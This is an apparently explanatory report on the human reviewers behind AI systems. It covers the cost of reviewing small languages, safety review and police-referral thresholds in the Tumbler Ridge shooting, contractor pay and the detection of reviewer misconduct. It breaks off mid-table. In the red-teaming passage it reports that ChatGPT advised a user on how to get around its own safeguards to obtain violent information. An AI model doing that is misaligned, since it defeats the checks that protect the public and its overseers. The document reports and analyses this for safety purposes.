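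TikTok's total number of moderators has since fallen by 41%, to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The total doesn't show which languages lost moderators. Social Media Today reports that TikTok made 94.1% of its removals in that period automatically, without human review. With 189 million EU users, TikTok has one moderator for about every 50,600 people. If it spread them evenly across users, a language with 100,000 users would have about two.

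### The minimum cost of a language

If the bank wants two reviewers and an adjudicator for each language, it needs three people per language. Suppose it keeps them available by guaranteeing each reviewer 40 paid hours a month and the adjudicator 10. At the hourly rates Zhao and colleagues paid, the reviewers cost 2 × 40 × $12 = $960 and the adjudicator costs 10 × $30 = $300. The bank therefore spends $1,260 a month on each language, even if no customer uses it.

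If a reply takes five minutes to review, both reviewers can label 480 replies in their 40 hours. The bank has to buy more hours to label more than that, so the cost per reply stays about the same above 480. The cost per reply rises quickly as the number of replies falls below 480.

| Replies reviewed per month | Monthly cost | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | $12,600 | $2.63 |
| 480 | $1,260 | $2.63 |
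| 48 | $1,260 | $26.25 |
| 12 | $1,260 | $105.00 |

Covering all 24 official EU languages would cost at least $30,240 a month, excluding recruitment, management and employer's costs. The bank could guarantee fewer hours, but a reviewer who reads 12 replies a month works only an hour in that time and may forget the details of the standard between cases.

Reviewing fewer replies also makes the estimated failure rate less precise. If reviewers pass all 48 replies in a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To measure small languages as precisely as large ones, the bank would need to review nearly as many replies in each, unless a language has so few conversations that reviewers can read them all.

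### Cheaper ways to cover small languages

The bank could have one team review cases in every language, using machine translation when no reviewer speaks the language. This works for checks that depend on records, such as whether the bank paid the refund. But the bank loses most of its ability to judge tone, dialect and local meaning, so the team should have a speaker of the language on call for messages like the customer's remark about life.

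A regional hub keeps more of that knowledge. The bank might, for instance, hire a team in Mexico City to review Spanish replies for all of Latin America. Sharing only the adjudicator saves little. If five languages split those 10 hours, the minimum for each falls from $1,260 to $1,020. Having the same reviewers cover several countries saves more, but they will know some of those countries less well. The institutes had this problem with Cantonese. They translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid.

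The bank could also have a model grader label every reply while people check a sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group behind the joint tests, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. That sample has to include replies the grader passed. In the Japanese data, all 52 replies the grader rejected were unacceptable, but so were about 8% of the 748 it passed. Someone who read only the rejected replies might have concluded that the grader made no mistakes.

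This option still requires someone who knows each language, though for fewer hours. The bank also has to accept that if the grader misses a bad reply outside the sample, no one will catch it. Newer graders may miss fewer, but the bank should check that in each language, since a grader that does well in French may not in Telugu.

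## Safety reviewers

A safety reviewer looks for signs that someone may get hurt. The bank can correct its false promise of 35 euros at any time, but if the customer meant the remark about life literally, a late or clumsy response could do irreversible harm. A label alone won't help that customer. Someone has to contact them, so safety reviewers need a way to act outside the conversation, which policy and service-quality reviewers seldom need.

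Serious cases are also rare. Suppose one in 5,000 of the bank's conversations contains a sign of suicide risk. A reviewer who reads 80 random conversations a day would find one about every three months, and the bank would miss nearly all the others. Companies therefore use software to pick out conversations for people to read.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes safety review for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which colleagues assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

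The bank's reviewers should still read some unflagged conversations, perhaps a random sample of those that mention debt. They also have to keep up with the flagged ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

### What specialists can judge

A generalist can recognise an open threat or a request for bomb-making instructions. Less obvious cases need a reviewer who knows what to look for, which differs by type of harm. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were.

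Misuse investigators connect accounts with each other and with events outside the chats. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case that began with AI-generated social media posts. Investigators traced them to a campaign promoting a self-described expert community in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. A reviewer who read only one of the conversations might have seen a harmless request for a post.

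Clinicians, such as psychologists and psychiatrists, can judge how serious a sign of distress is and how to respond. A generalist might dismiss the bank customer's remark as a figure of speech, or panic and call the police. A clinician would want to know whether the customer had a plan, the means to carry it out or a history of attempts, and would probably have someone ask. Clinicians can't diagnose a person from one message, and they may disagree about how to read it.

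Distress also calls for a different response from a threat to others. OpenAI has said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*. ChatGPT instead directs users to local crisis services. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent when its software and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, but it doesn't share the conversation.

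Child-protection specialists identify illegal images and signs that a child is in danger now. OpenAI reports both to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that reviews the reports and forwards them to the police. In the worst cases, such as continuing abuse, OpenAI sends extra information. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the center for the first half of 2026, although several may concern the same user or image. Reviewing a threat, unlike identifying an illegal image, requires predicting what someone will do.

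Weapons specialists judge whether an answer would help someone cause harm. A frightening description with nothing usable in it is less dangerous than a dull list of quantities that supplies the one step an attacker lacked. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons but tries to leave out operational detail. A generalist can't always tell where that detail begins.

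Adversarial testers, often called red-teamers, try to make the system fail before a malicious user does. They need to think of requests the designers did not expect and keep trying after a refusal. They might look for a weakness like the one the magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine found that ChatGPT had advised a user on how to get around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. OpenAI's reviewers read some of the user's conversations and decided not to call the police, and the user later carried out a school shooting.

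### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Reviewers read the conversations, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, attacked family members at home and then people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge.

Eight victims died: the attacker's mother and 11-year-old half-brother, five pupils and a school staff member. B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), from the provincial branch of Canada's federal police, confirms the total. Some reports give nine deaths because they include the attacker. Early reports gave ten because the police wrongly believed another victim had died, as CTV News explained the next day.

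Reports put the number of injured at between about 25 and 27. Fraser Valley Today's *10 people deceased, 25 injured after shootings at school and home* (2026) quotes a police statement that medical staff were assessing about 25 people with less serious injuries, and that two others had been airlifted to hospital. Some later reports probably included those two in their count and others did not.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. The reviewers had considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a breach, but no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

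About a dozen employees discussed the case at the time, and some disagreed with their colleagues and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The software and the first reviewers had therefore identified the case, and the outcome depended on how OpenAI defined a case worth reporting and who applied that definition.

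The word "imminent" probably mattered a lot. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even someone who had predicted it correctly could have struggled to call it imminent in June. A threshold that requires imminence tends to exclude early warnings, which give the police the most time to act.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, regular checks on the thresholds its software uses, and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the name.

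According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 Tumbler Ridge account to the police if it discovered the account under the new criteria. But OpenAI's staff now know how the case ended, which makes the warning signs easier to see. OpenAI could test the claim by mixing the account's conversations with similar ones that led to no attack, and giving them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case. If the reviewers referred the account along with most of the others, OpenAI could catch it under the new criteria only by reporting a great many people.

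OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so it may have changed some of them before the attack, though O'Leary gives no exact dates. If it did, applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned might have led it to call the police while the attacker was still planning.

### Who made the decision

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The article also reports that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats, so OpenAI could set its own threshold for reporting them and change it again.

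Families of seven victims sued OpenAI that month. On 2 September, people who were at the school filed another 30 complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations and public policy overruled the team.

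Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this. He told Bond that Chris Lehane, the head of that department, had no part in the decision, that public relations did not influence it, and that the investigators report to Kwon. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

Outsiders have had trouble checking either account. British Columbia, which filed its own lawsuit in September, says OpenAI refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). It has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to the title of a Global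 News report.

Whoever is right, a company can prevent this kind of dispute by recording what the reviewers recommended, who made the final decision and why. At the bank, a manager might overrule a safety reviewer who wants to phone a customer, but should have to sign the refusal. The reviewer should also be able to appeal to someone outside sales and communications. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that this isn't enough, because the only people inspecting the safety systems are those who profit from the product. Marple wants an independent authority with power over the companies.

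### Where to set the threshold

The argument for referring more cases to the police is that they can find out things a reviewer can't. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and the police say they are reviewing all their previous contacts with the attacker. An officer who had all this information might have worried more than someone who saw only the chats.

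A Florida case shows how a referral can work. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Officers visited the woman and learned that he had been harassing her by phone and on social media. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report.

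He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns. His lawyer later said that he owned none, according to the South Korean report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). A reviewer could not have determined from the conversation whether he had any guns.

It's much less clear what a referral would have achieved in Tumbler Ridge. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports British Columbia's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. But three days after the attack, the police said they had never seized the main gun used at the school and did not know where it came from, so a visit in June 2025 might not have found it. The visit might still have led to treatment or closer supervision, so the call would have offered a chance of preventing the attack.

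People who favour a high threshold for reporting users to the police worry that reviewers would report people who pose no threat. Many users write crime fiction, describe violent thoughts they would never act on, or vent after an argument. If they fear being reported, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it might have persuaded to seek help. OpenAI's legal team argued for protecting users' privacy when staff pushed for more referrals, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

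A mistaken referral can do serious harm. Armed officers who arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis may make the situation more dangerous. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after a referral from OpenAI. They accuse him of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers, which his lawyer denies. The referral may have saved the child, but if the farmer is innocent, it led to his wrongful detention.

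In both the Florida and the Brazilian case, investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies protects no one's privacy, since a machine wrote them, and it may change how the messages read. A violent sentence might answer a question from ChatGPT or continue a story it had helped write. OpenAI's own reviewers assess the surrounding conversation for this reason, and the police need it too.

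False referrals add up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that software flags 100,000 accounts in a year, and 20 belong to people who will carry out an attack. With a high threshold, reviewers refer 10 of the attackers and 0.1% of the other users, or about 100 people. With a low threshold, they refer 16 of the attackers and 2% of the other users, or about 2,000 people.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
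|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 10 | 16 |
| Attackers missed | 10 | 4 |
| Other people referred | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share of referrals that concern an attacker | 9% | 0.8% |

The low threshold catches six more attackers and adds 1,900 false referrals, or about 317 for each additional attacker. If the police could stop only one in four of the attackers they hear about, there would be about 1,270 more false referrals for each additional attack prevented. With two future attackers among the 100,000 accounts instead of 20, these ratios would be ten times as high.

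Whether 317 is too many depends on what happens to those people. Many would accept that number for a chance to stop a school shooting if an officer trained in mental health called each person to talk, but far fewer would if armed police searched 317 homes. Some "false" referrals will also do good. The man in Florida might never have killed anyone, but the police found a woman who needed protection from him.

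With better judgement, reviewers can make fewer false referrals without missing more attackers. Suppose clinicians and investigators help them recognise fiction and venting, so that at the low threshold they refer 0.5% of the other users instead of 2%. The number of additional false referrals per attacker then falls from 317 to about 67.

According to Inshorts, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, but it referred more than 200 between July and September 2026. At that pace it would refer over 800 in a year, more than 26 times as many as before. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it has not published how many led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they came from. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can work out the table's figures for OpenAI.

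OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't promised to include these numbers. The most useful would be the share of referrals that police considered worth pursuing, and the results of checking a random sample of the cases reviewers dismissed.

### Copilot's image reviewers

People also come across harmful material in jobs unrelated to safety. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 28 September 2026) reports that at least hundreds of contractors judge how well Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, edits the pictures that users upload. Many of the requests are sexual. Users have asked Copilot to shorten a real woman's skirt, enlarge women's breasts or put people into sexual positions.

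The contractors had to judge whether Copilot had handled requests well. One complained on an internal message board about having to decide which model had produced the "appropriate bust size". Others saw material promoting anorexia, and one reported a request that seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of a group of young girls.

Microsoft told reviewers to trust their intuition and choose the edit that immediately looked better. That is sensible advice for pictures of a garden, but when a picture sexualises someone who may not have agreed to it, the edit that looks better may be the more harmful one. If Microsoft trains its model on such choices, the model could learn to carry out requests that it should refuse.

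Quality reviewers therefore need a way to reject both images and send the case to a safety team, without losing pay for the unfinished task. OpenAI's Project Lily contractors have instructions to escalate safety concerns, as Cox reported two weeks earlier. Companies should also give reviewers a short list of things to escalate, such as a sexualised child or a credible threat, because people hired for their visual judgement can't be expected to know the legal boundaries. The safety team can then choose the exact hazard category.

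Consent is a problem for the people in the pictures as well as for the reviewers. A Copilot user can at least read Microsoft's terms, but a woman whose photograph someone else uploads may never learn that a contractor has seen it. One contractor told Cox that faces were always visible. Microsoft could blur them when the task is to judge a background or clothing, though reviewers would still need to see a face to check whether an edit had distorted it.

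Reviewers can consent only if they know what the work involves. A job description like "rating image quality" doesn't prepare an applicant for pro-anorexia content. A recruiter should describe the worst material that reviewers have recently seen, say roughly how often it appears, and let people decline particular categories. Someone with a history of eating disorders could then avoid those images without having to explain why. Contractors who fear losing their next assignment may still feel unable to refuse, so a company should also check whether those who decline receive less work.

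### Limiting exposure and supporting reviewers

For years, AI companies have relied on people to read disturbing material. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports on outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. The Copilot messages show that reviewers still encounter such material and that some find it upsetting. Because the messages come from contractors who chose to speak up, they can't show how many reviewers suffer lasting harm.

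The surest way to protect reviewers is to keep them from seeing material they don't need to see. OpenAI uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, so software can recognise an illegal image without anyone looking at it again. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a further detection tool in November 2026. Some new images will still need a human decision. Reviewers could see these small, blurred and in grey at first, and reveal more only if they can't decide.

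A company can also limit the hours that each person spends on such work. In the invented example, if each of the 100,000 flagged accounts takes ten minutes to review, the queue takes about 16,700 hours a year. Eleven people could clear it by working on it seven hours a day for 220 days. With a limit of four hours a day, the company would need 19 people. It would recover part of the cost of the eight extra salaries, because the reviewers could spend their remaining hours on harmless conversations or on training.

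Limiting reviewers' exposure does little to ease the strain of making decisions. Kwon told Bond that OpenAI's investigators know they may make a decision they'll think about for the rest of their lives. Two people should therefore share responsibility for any decision not to act on a serious case. If the bank's reviewer escalates the customer's remark, someone should later tell the reviewer whether a colleague reached the customer.

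Counselling should be confidential and available during paid hours, to contractors as well as employees. A reviewer who suspects that the counsellor reports to a manager will probably keep quiet. The bank should also ask reviewers regularly about sleep, distress and whether they want a different queue, and compare the answers before and after it introduces blurring or shorter shifts. Counting visits to the counselling service would be a poor substitute, since low use could mean that reviewers are well or that they don't trust the service.

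## How the review workforce is layered, paid and checked

A company with more than a handful of reviewers usually arranges them in layers, with many people at the bottom reading most of the outputs and a few at the top deciding what the rules mean. Job titles vary, but the work tends to divide the same way. Generalists label ordinary cases, and specialists take cases that depend on a language, a profession or a type of harm. Leads run teams, answer questions and recheck some of their team's labels. Experts label the reference set and settle disputes that leads can't. Policy authors write the judgement standard.

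Cases go up through these layers and decisions come back down. At the bank, a generalist could label the false refund promise without help but would send the customer's remark about life to a safety specialist. If two generalists disagree about whether a 35-euro promise is a major failure, their lead decides. If leads keep deciding such cases differently, an expert rules on it and the policy author adds an example to the standard. Each decision has to come down with its reason, because a generalist who hears only "major" won't know how to label a promise of 20 euros.

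Layering reviewers mainly saves money. Suppose the bank reviews 10,000 replies a month, and generalists earn $20 an hour and specialists $90. At five minutes a reply, generalists can read everything for about $16,700. If they pass 5% of the replies to specialists, who spend 15 minutes on each, the total rises to about $28,000. Specialists would cost $75,000 to read everything, even at five minutes a reply.

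The drawback is that specialists see only the replies generalists send them. For another $4,500, the bank could have specialists review 200 random replies that generalists had not passed on, and roughly estimate how often generalists miss something important.

People in the top layer often work for a different company from those in the bottom one. In Stagecraft, an OpenAI project, 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers write realistic work tasks for training ChatGPT. Each submission gets two reviews at Handshake AI, the firm that hires the freelancers, and a third at OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026).

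### Why contractors employ most reviewers

Large AI companies hire most of their reviewers through outside firms, partly because these firms can expand and shrink a team quickly. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, put its first 25 "super raters" to work on Google's AI products in May 2023. By that summer it was hiring up to 20 people a week, and when that wasn't enough it turned to staffing agencies, as Fraizer reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025). An organiser at the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors.

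Outsourcing also shifts legal responsibility. Google told Fraizer that the GlobalLogic raters are Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. In January 2025 the US labour board ruled that Google jointly employed a different group of contract workers, which would have required it to bargain with them. A court nullified the decision in April.

Every firm in the chain takes a share of the money. Raters who came to GlobalLogic through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of what their colleagues did, according to Fraizer. Business Standard reports that super raters on GlobalLogic's payroll earned $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontracted ones earned $18 to $22 for the same work. A long chain probably also slows down questions, because an agency worker who finds a rule unclear may have to go through GlobalLogic to reach anyone at Google who can change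 the wording.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

The journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for an article that the Guardian published on 11 September 2025. The sociologist Casilli reproduces the article in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). The workers rate and moderate the output of Google's chatbot Gemini and of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for super raters. Many of the first recruits were teachers, and others were writers or had doctorates in subjects such as physics.

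Super raters include small groups with highly specialised knowledge, but they aren't always a higher layer of the workforce. Fraizer found that super raters did the same kind of work as generalists and earned more because they usually had a master's degree or a doctorate.

Workers told the Guardian that the super rater team grew from 25 to almost 2,000, and that layoffs in 2025 left about 1,500 raters of both kinds. Other counts differ. Fortune (2025) reports a February 2025 union complaint that put the whole group at around 1,800, and Fraizer gives about 1,400 in May. The figure of almost 2,000 may describe an earlier peak, or include agency workers whom the union left out. Still, the counts suggest that GlobalLogic built the team in about two years and then cut it by several hundred people within months.

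The raters who stayed had less time for each task. One rater's timer fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate replies of about 500 words each. Two such replies take about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If each contains five factual claims, she has roughly a minute to check each claim and no time to write anything. At $21 an hour, the shorter timer cuts the cost of a task from $10.50 to $5.25, but this is a saving only if the ratings remain as good.

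Another worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, started with less than a week of training and was told to put quality before quantity. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Her work included entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about.

When two raters disagreed, they held a consensus meeting. One worker said the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their answers. Casilli, quoted in the article, said that people with more cultural capital or motivation tend to sway such groups. The harm is hard to see afterwards because the record shows two people in agreement. A company can limit it by storing each rater's first label before the meeting and having a third person decide any case still in dispute.

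Raters had other ways to get help, but GlobalLogic restricted some of them. After union members circulated a survey on pay and conditions in January 2025, the company banned using its social channels during working hours. Fraizer reports that content moderators were later ordered not to ask each other too many questions, even though GlobalLogic expected them to be 97% accurate. Moderators who can't ask about an unclear rule have to guess, and they may guess differently.

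### The rule against skipping unfamiliar subjects

Until December 2024, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to judge it. Under the new rule, they could no longer skip such prompts and had to rate the parts they understood, adding a note that they didn't know the field, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which summarises a TechCrunch report. One super rater told the Guardian that he had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics for accuracy, though he had no knowledge of either.

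Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is a fair defence of the rule, since a layperson can tell whether an explanation of a drug is readable. But it works only if Google separates style ratings from accuracy ratings and uses the notes to discard accuracy ratings from people who didn't know the subject.

Google also told both outlets that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms or models. In the Guardian it described them as one of many "aggregated data points" that help it measure how well its systems work. But laypeople who rate medical answers are likely to make the same mistake of passing wrong answers that sound right, so combining their ratings won't remove it. Google's statement also covers only ratings, not the improved answers reviewers write for its models.

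### Pay in 2026

Advertised pay in 2026 was much higher than GlobalLogic's raters earned. The commercial job board AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). The same site publishes *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compares platforms and types of work. Its figures cover people who write tasks and test questions as well as those who judge outputs.

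Nieman Lab interviewed a freelancer who rates real chat histories on the platform Outlier. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reports on more than 100 former investment bankers who write prompts and build financial models for OpenAI. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, who are at the lower end of the range.

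| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, median | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity, survey |
| Generalist raters, GlobalLogic, 2025 | from $16 | The Guardian, workers' accounts |
| Rating chats on Outlier, most projects | $17–20 | Nieman Lab, one worker's account |
| Super raters, GlobalLogic, 2025 | from $21 | The Guardian, workers' accounts |
| Safety testing, median, December 2026 | $90 | AITraining.jobs, advertised |
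| Former investment bankers, 2025 | $150 | El Chmouri, documents |
| Law, medicine and finance, December 2026 | $24–300 | AITraining.jobs, advertised |

The last two rows from AITraining.jobs cover roles open to US residents. The range for law, medicine and finance runs from the median at Volga Partners, the lowest-paying platform, to the median at Surge AI, the highest-paying. Some of this gap must come from differences between the jobs, because the category includes both doctors and bookkeepers. But pay for medicine and nursing alone ranges from $37 at one platform to $180 at another, so a company can't judge how expert its reviewers are by what it pays for them.

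An advertised hourly rate is also a poor guide to weekly income. Mercor, which hires contractors for AI companies, offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week in its listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. Someone working 15 hours at $55 would earn $825, slightly less than the $840 a GlobalLogic super rater would earn in 40 hours at $21.

Unpaid waiting lowers the real hourly rate further. In the union's survey, workers had a median of 29 paid hours a week, and 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits three more hours without pay earns about $13.60 an hour. The union was campaigning for better pay, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so these figures may not represent the whole workforce.

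The survey's findings on training and time are also relevant to label quality. Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained to do. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated time said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

### Reviewers who check other reviewers

Some OpenAI projects are far larger than Project Lily, with more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the others' work. Cox obtained a guide for these checkers, whose job includes catching colleagues who have an AI model do their work.

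The checkers may not use AI-detection software such as GPTZero, which the guide calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, overuse of dashes and work finished very quickly. The guide tells them to judge the overall pattern and never to tell a suspect what made them suspicious, because people could then hide their AI use more easily. The checkers may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate a comment.

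Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

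Such use is hard for OpenAI to tolerate, even when the answers are good, because the company is paying for human opinions. If contractors copy theirs from a model, the model's mistakes will be recorded as human judgements. Cox also notes that models can get worse when developers train them further on AI-written text.

Judging by style will produce false accusations. If 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and checkers catch 70% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will accuse 700 contractors who used AI and 450 who didn't. Looking for a pattern across many tasks should reduce the number of false accusations. But contractors can't easily defend themselves if they don't know why they are suspected, so someone other than the original checker should review the case before anyone is dismissed.

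Checkers can recognise AI-written text only where a task requires writing. A reviewer who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and then clicks the one it picks leaves no text to examine. If the reviewer also waits a few minutes before clicking, a check for answers given too quickly fails too. Testing reviewers against a reference set won't help much, since a good model may choose the right reply as often as a careful person.

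Reference sets work better against carelessness. They might have exposed the contractor who told Cox about sabotaging training with random or deliberately bad choices. Suppose a company hides 20 comparisons with known answers among ordinary tasks, and careful raters get 90% of them right. If it investigates anyone who gets fewer than 16 right, it will investigate about 4% of careful raters and more than 99% of those who choose at random.

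A more restrained saboteur would probably go undetected. Someone who is careful on nine tasks out of ten and deliberately picks the wrong reply on the tenth would average 82% right, and would score 16 or more about seven times in ten. Longer tests would catch more of these saboteurs, but one who recognises the test questions can answer them all correctly.

Companies also check details unrelated to the labels. Handshake AI suspended some contractors on OpenAI projects and withheld thousands of dollars in pay, according to Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*, which summarises a Business Insider report. The reported reasons for the suspensions were discrepancies in credentials, work done outside the US, or tasks that took longer than the company's benchmarks. Time limits can punish careful contractors, because someone who looks up every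 claim may seem to be padding their hours. Working fast carries a risk too, since it may look like using AI.

### China's standard for labelling work

China has a national standard for how companies should train, assign and check people who label data for generative AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued GB/T 45674-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*, in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The standard covers labelling for training, including ranking a model's replies, but not approving replies before they reach a customer.

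SAMR classes the standard as recommended, so it is not mandatory in itself. Companies may still have a reason to comply, because another standard, on the security of generative AI services, recommends this one for questions about labelling. That other standard supports official registration and evaluation, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also includes the labelling recommendation.

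The final text divides the work among four roles. Labellers produce the labels, and checkers control their quality. Arbitrators resolve disagreements between labellers, and supervisors inspect samples of everyone's work. If an arbitrator can't approve a disputed label, the company must discard it or send it back for relabelling. At GlobalLogic, an arbitrator could have settled the cases that two raters argued over in a meeting.

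Before starting, labellers must complete training and pass an exam on the law, the labelling rules, the software, data security and how to recognise risks. The company must keep a record of the exam and suspend or disqualify anyone who fails a repeat exam. It must also record who made each correction, what they changed and when. With these records, a company could trace a series of bad labels to one person or one badly worded rule.

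CSET also translated a draft from April 2024, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), which English-language readers may mistake for the final version. The two texts differ on several important points:

| Provision | Translated draft (2024) | Final text (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and new exam | Periodically | Periodically or after a major change to the rules |
| Separation of roles | Nobody may hold two roles in one task | The labeller and the checker must be different people |
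| Safety examples | At least 30% of labels for fine-tuning | At least 3% of all labels |
| Manual checks | Checkers inspect samples | Randomly chosen people who did not work on the batch inspect samples |
| More than 5% of safety labels fail | Discard the batch | Discard the batch |

The new retraining rule is an improvement, because a labeller who passed an exam in January may be applying an outdated rule by June. A change like GlobalLogic's 2025 revision of its rule on repeating slurs would probably require a new exam. But the final text weakens the separation of roles, because a checker who rejects a label could also be the arbitrator who decides whether the rejection was right.

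A 3% share of 100,000 labels is only 3,000 safety examples. The final text also recommends at least 200 examples for each main type of risk. "Safety" is broader here than in most of the reviews described so far. CSET notes that the draft includes censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule, so reviewers elsewhere may see a failure in a label that meets the standard.

The 5% rule gives companies a clear reason to reject bad work, but its effect depends on how many labels they inspect, and SAMR doesn't set a sample size. If 8% of a batch's safety labels are bad and the company inspects 100 of them, it will find five or fewer bad ones, and so accept the batch, about 18% of the time. Inspecting more labels would make that mistake less likely.

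### Employees, contractors and expert marketplaces

The bank could employ its own reviewers, hire a firm like GlobalLogic, or find experts through a marketplace such as Mercor. Comparing hourly rates would be misleading, because every new reviewer has to learn the bank's judgement standard before their labels are much use. The following example uses invented figures and assumes each reviewer needs 20 paid hours to learn the standard.

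| | Cost per paid hour | Hours before leaving | Cost per hour of useful review |
|---|---|---|---|
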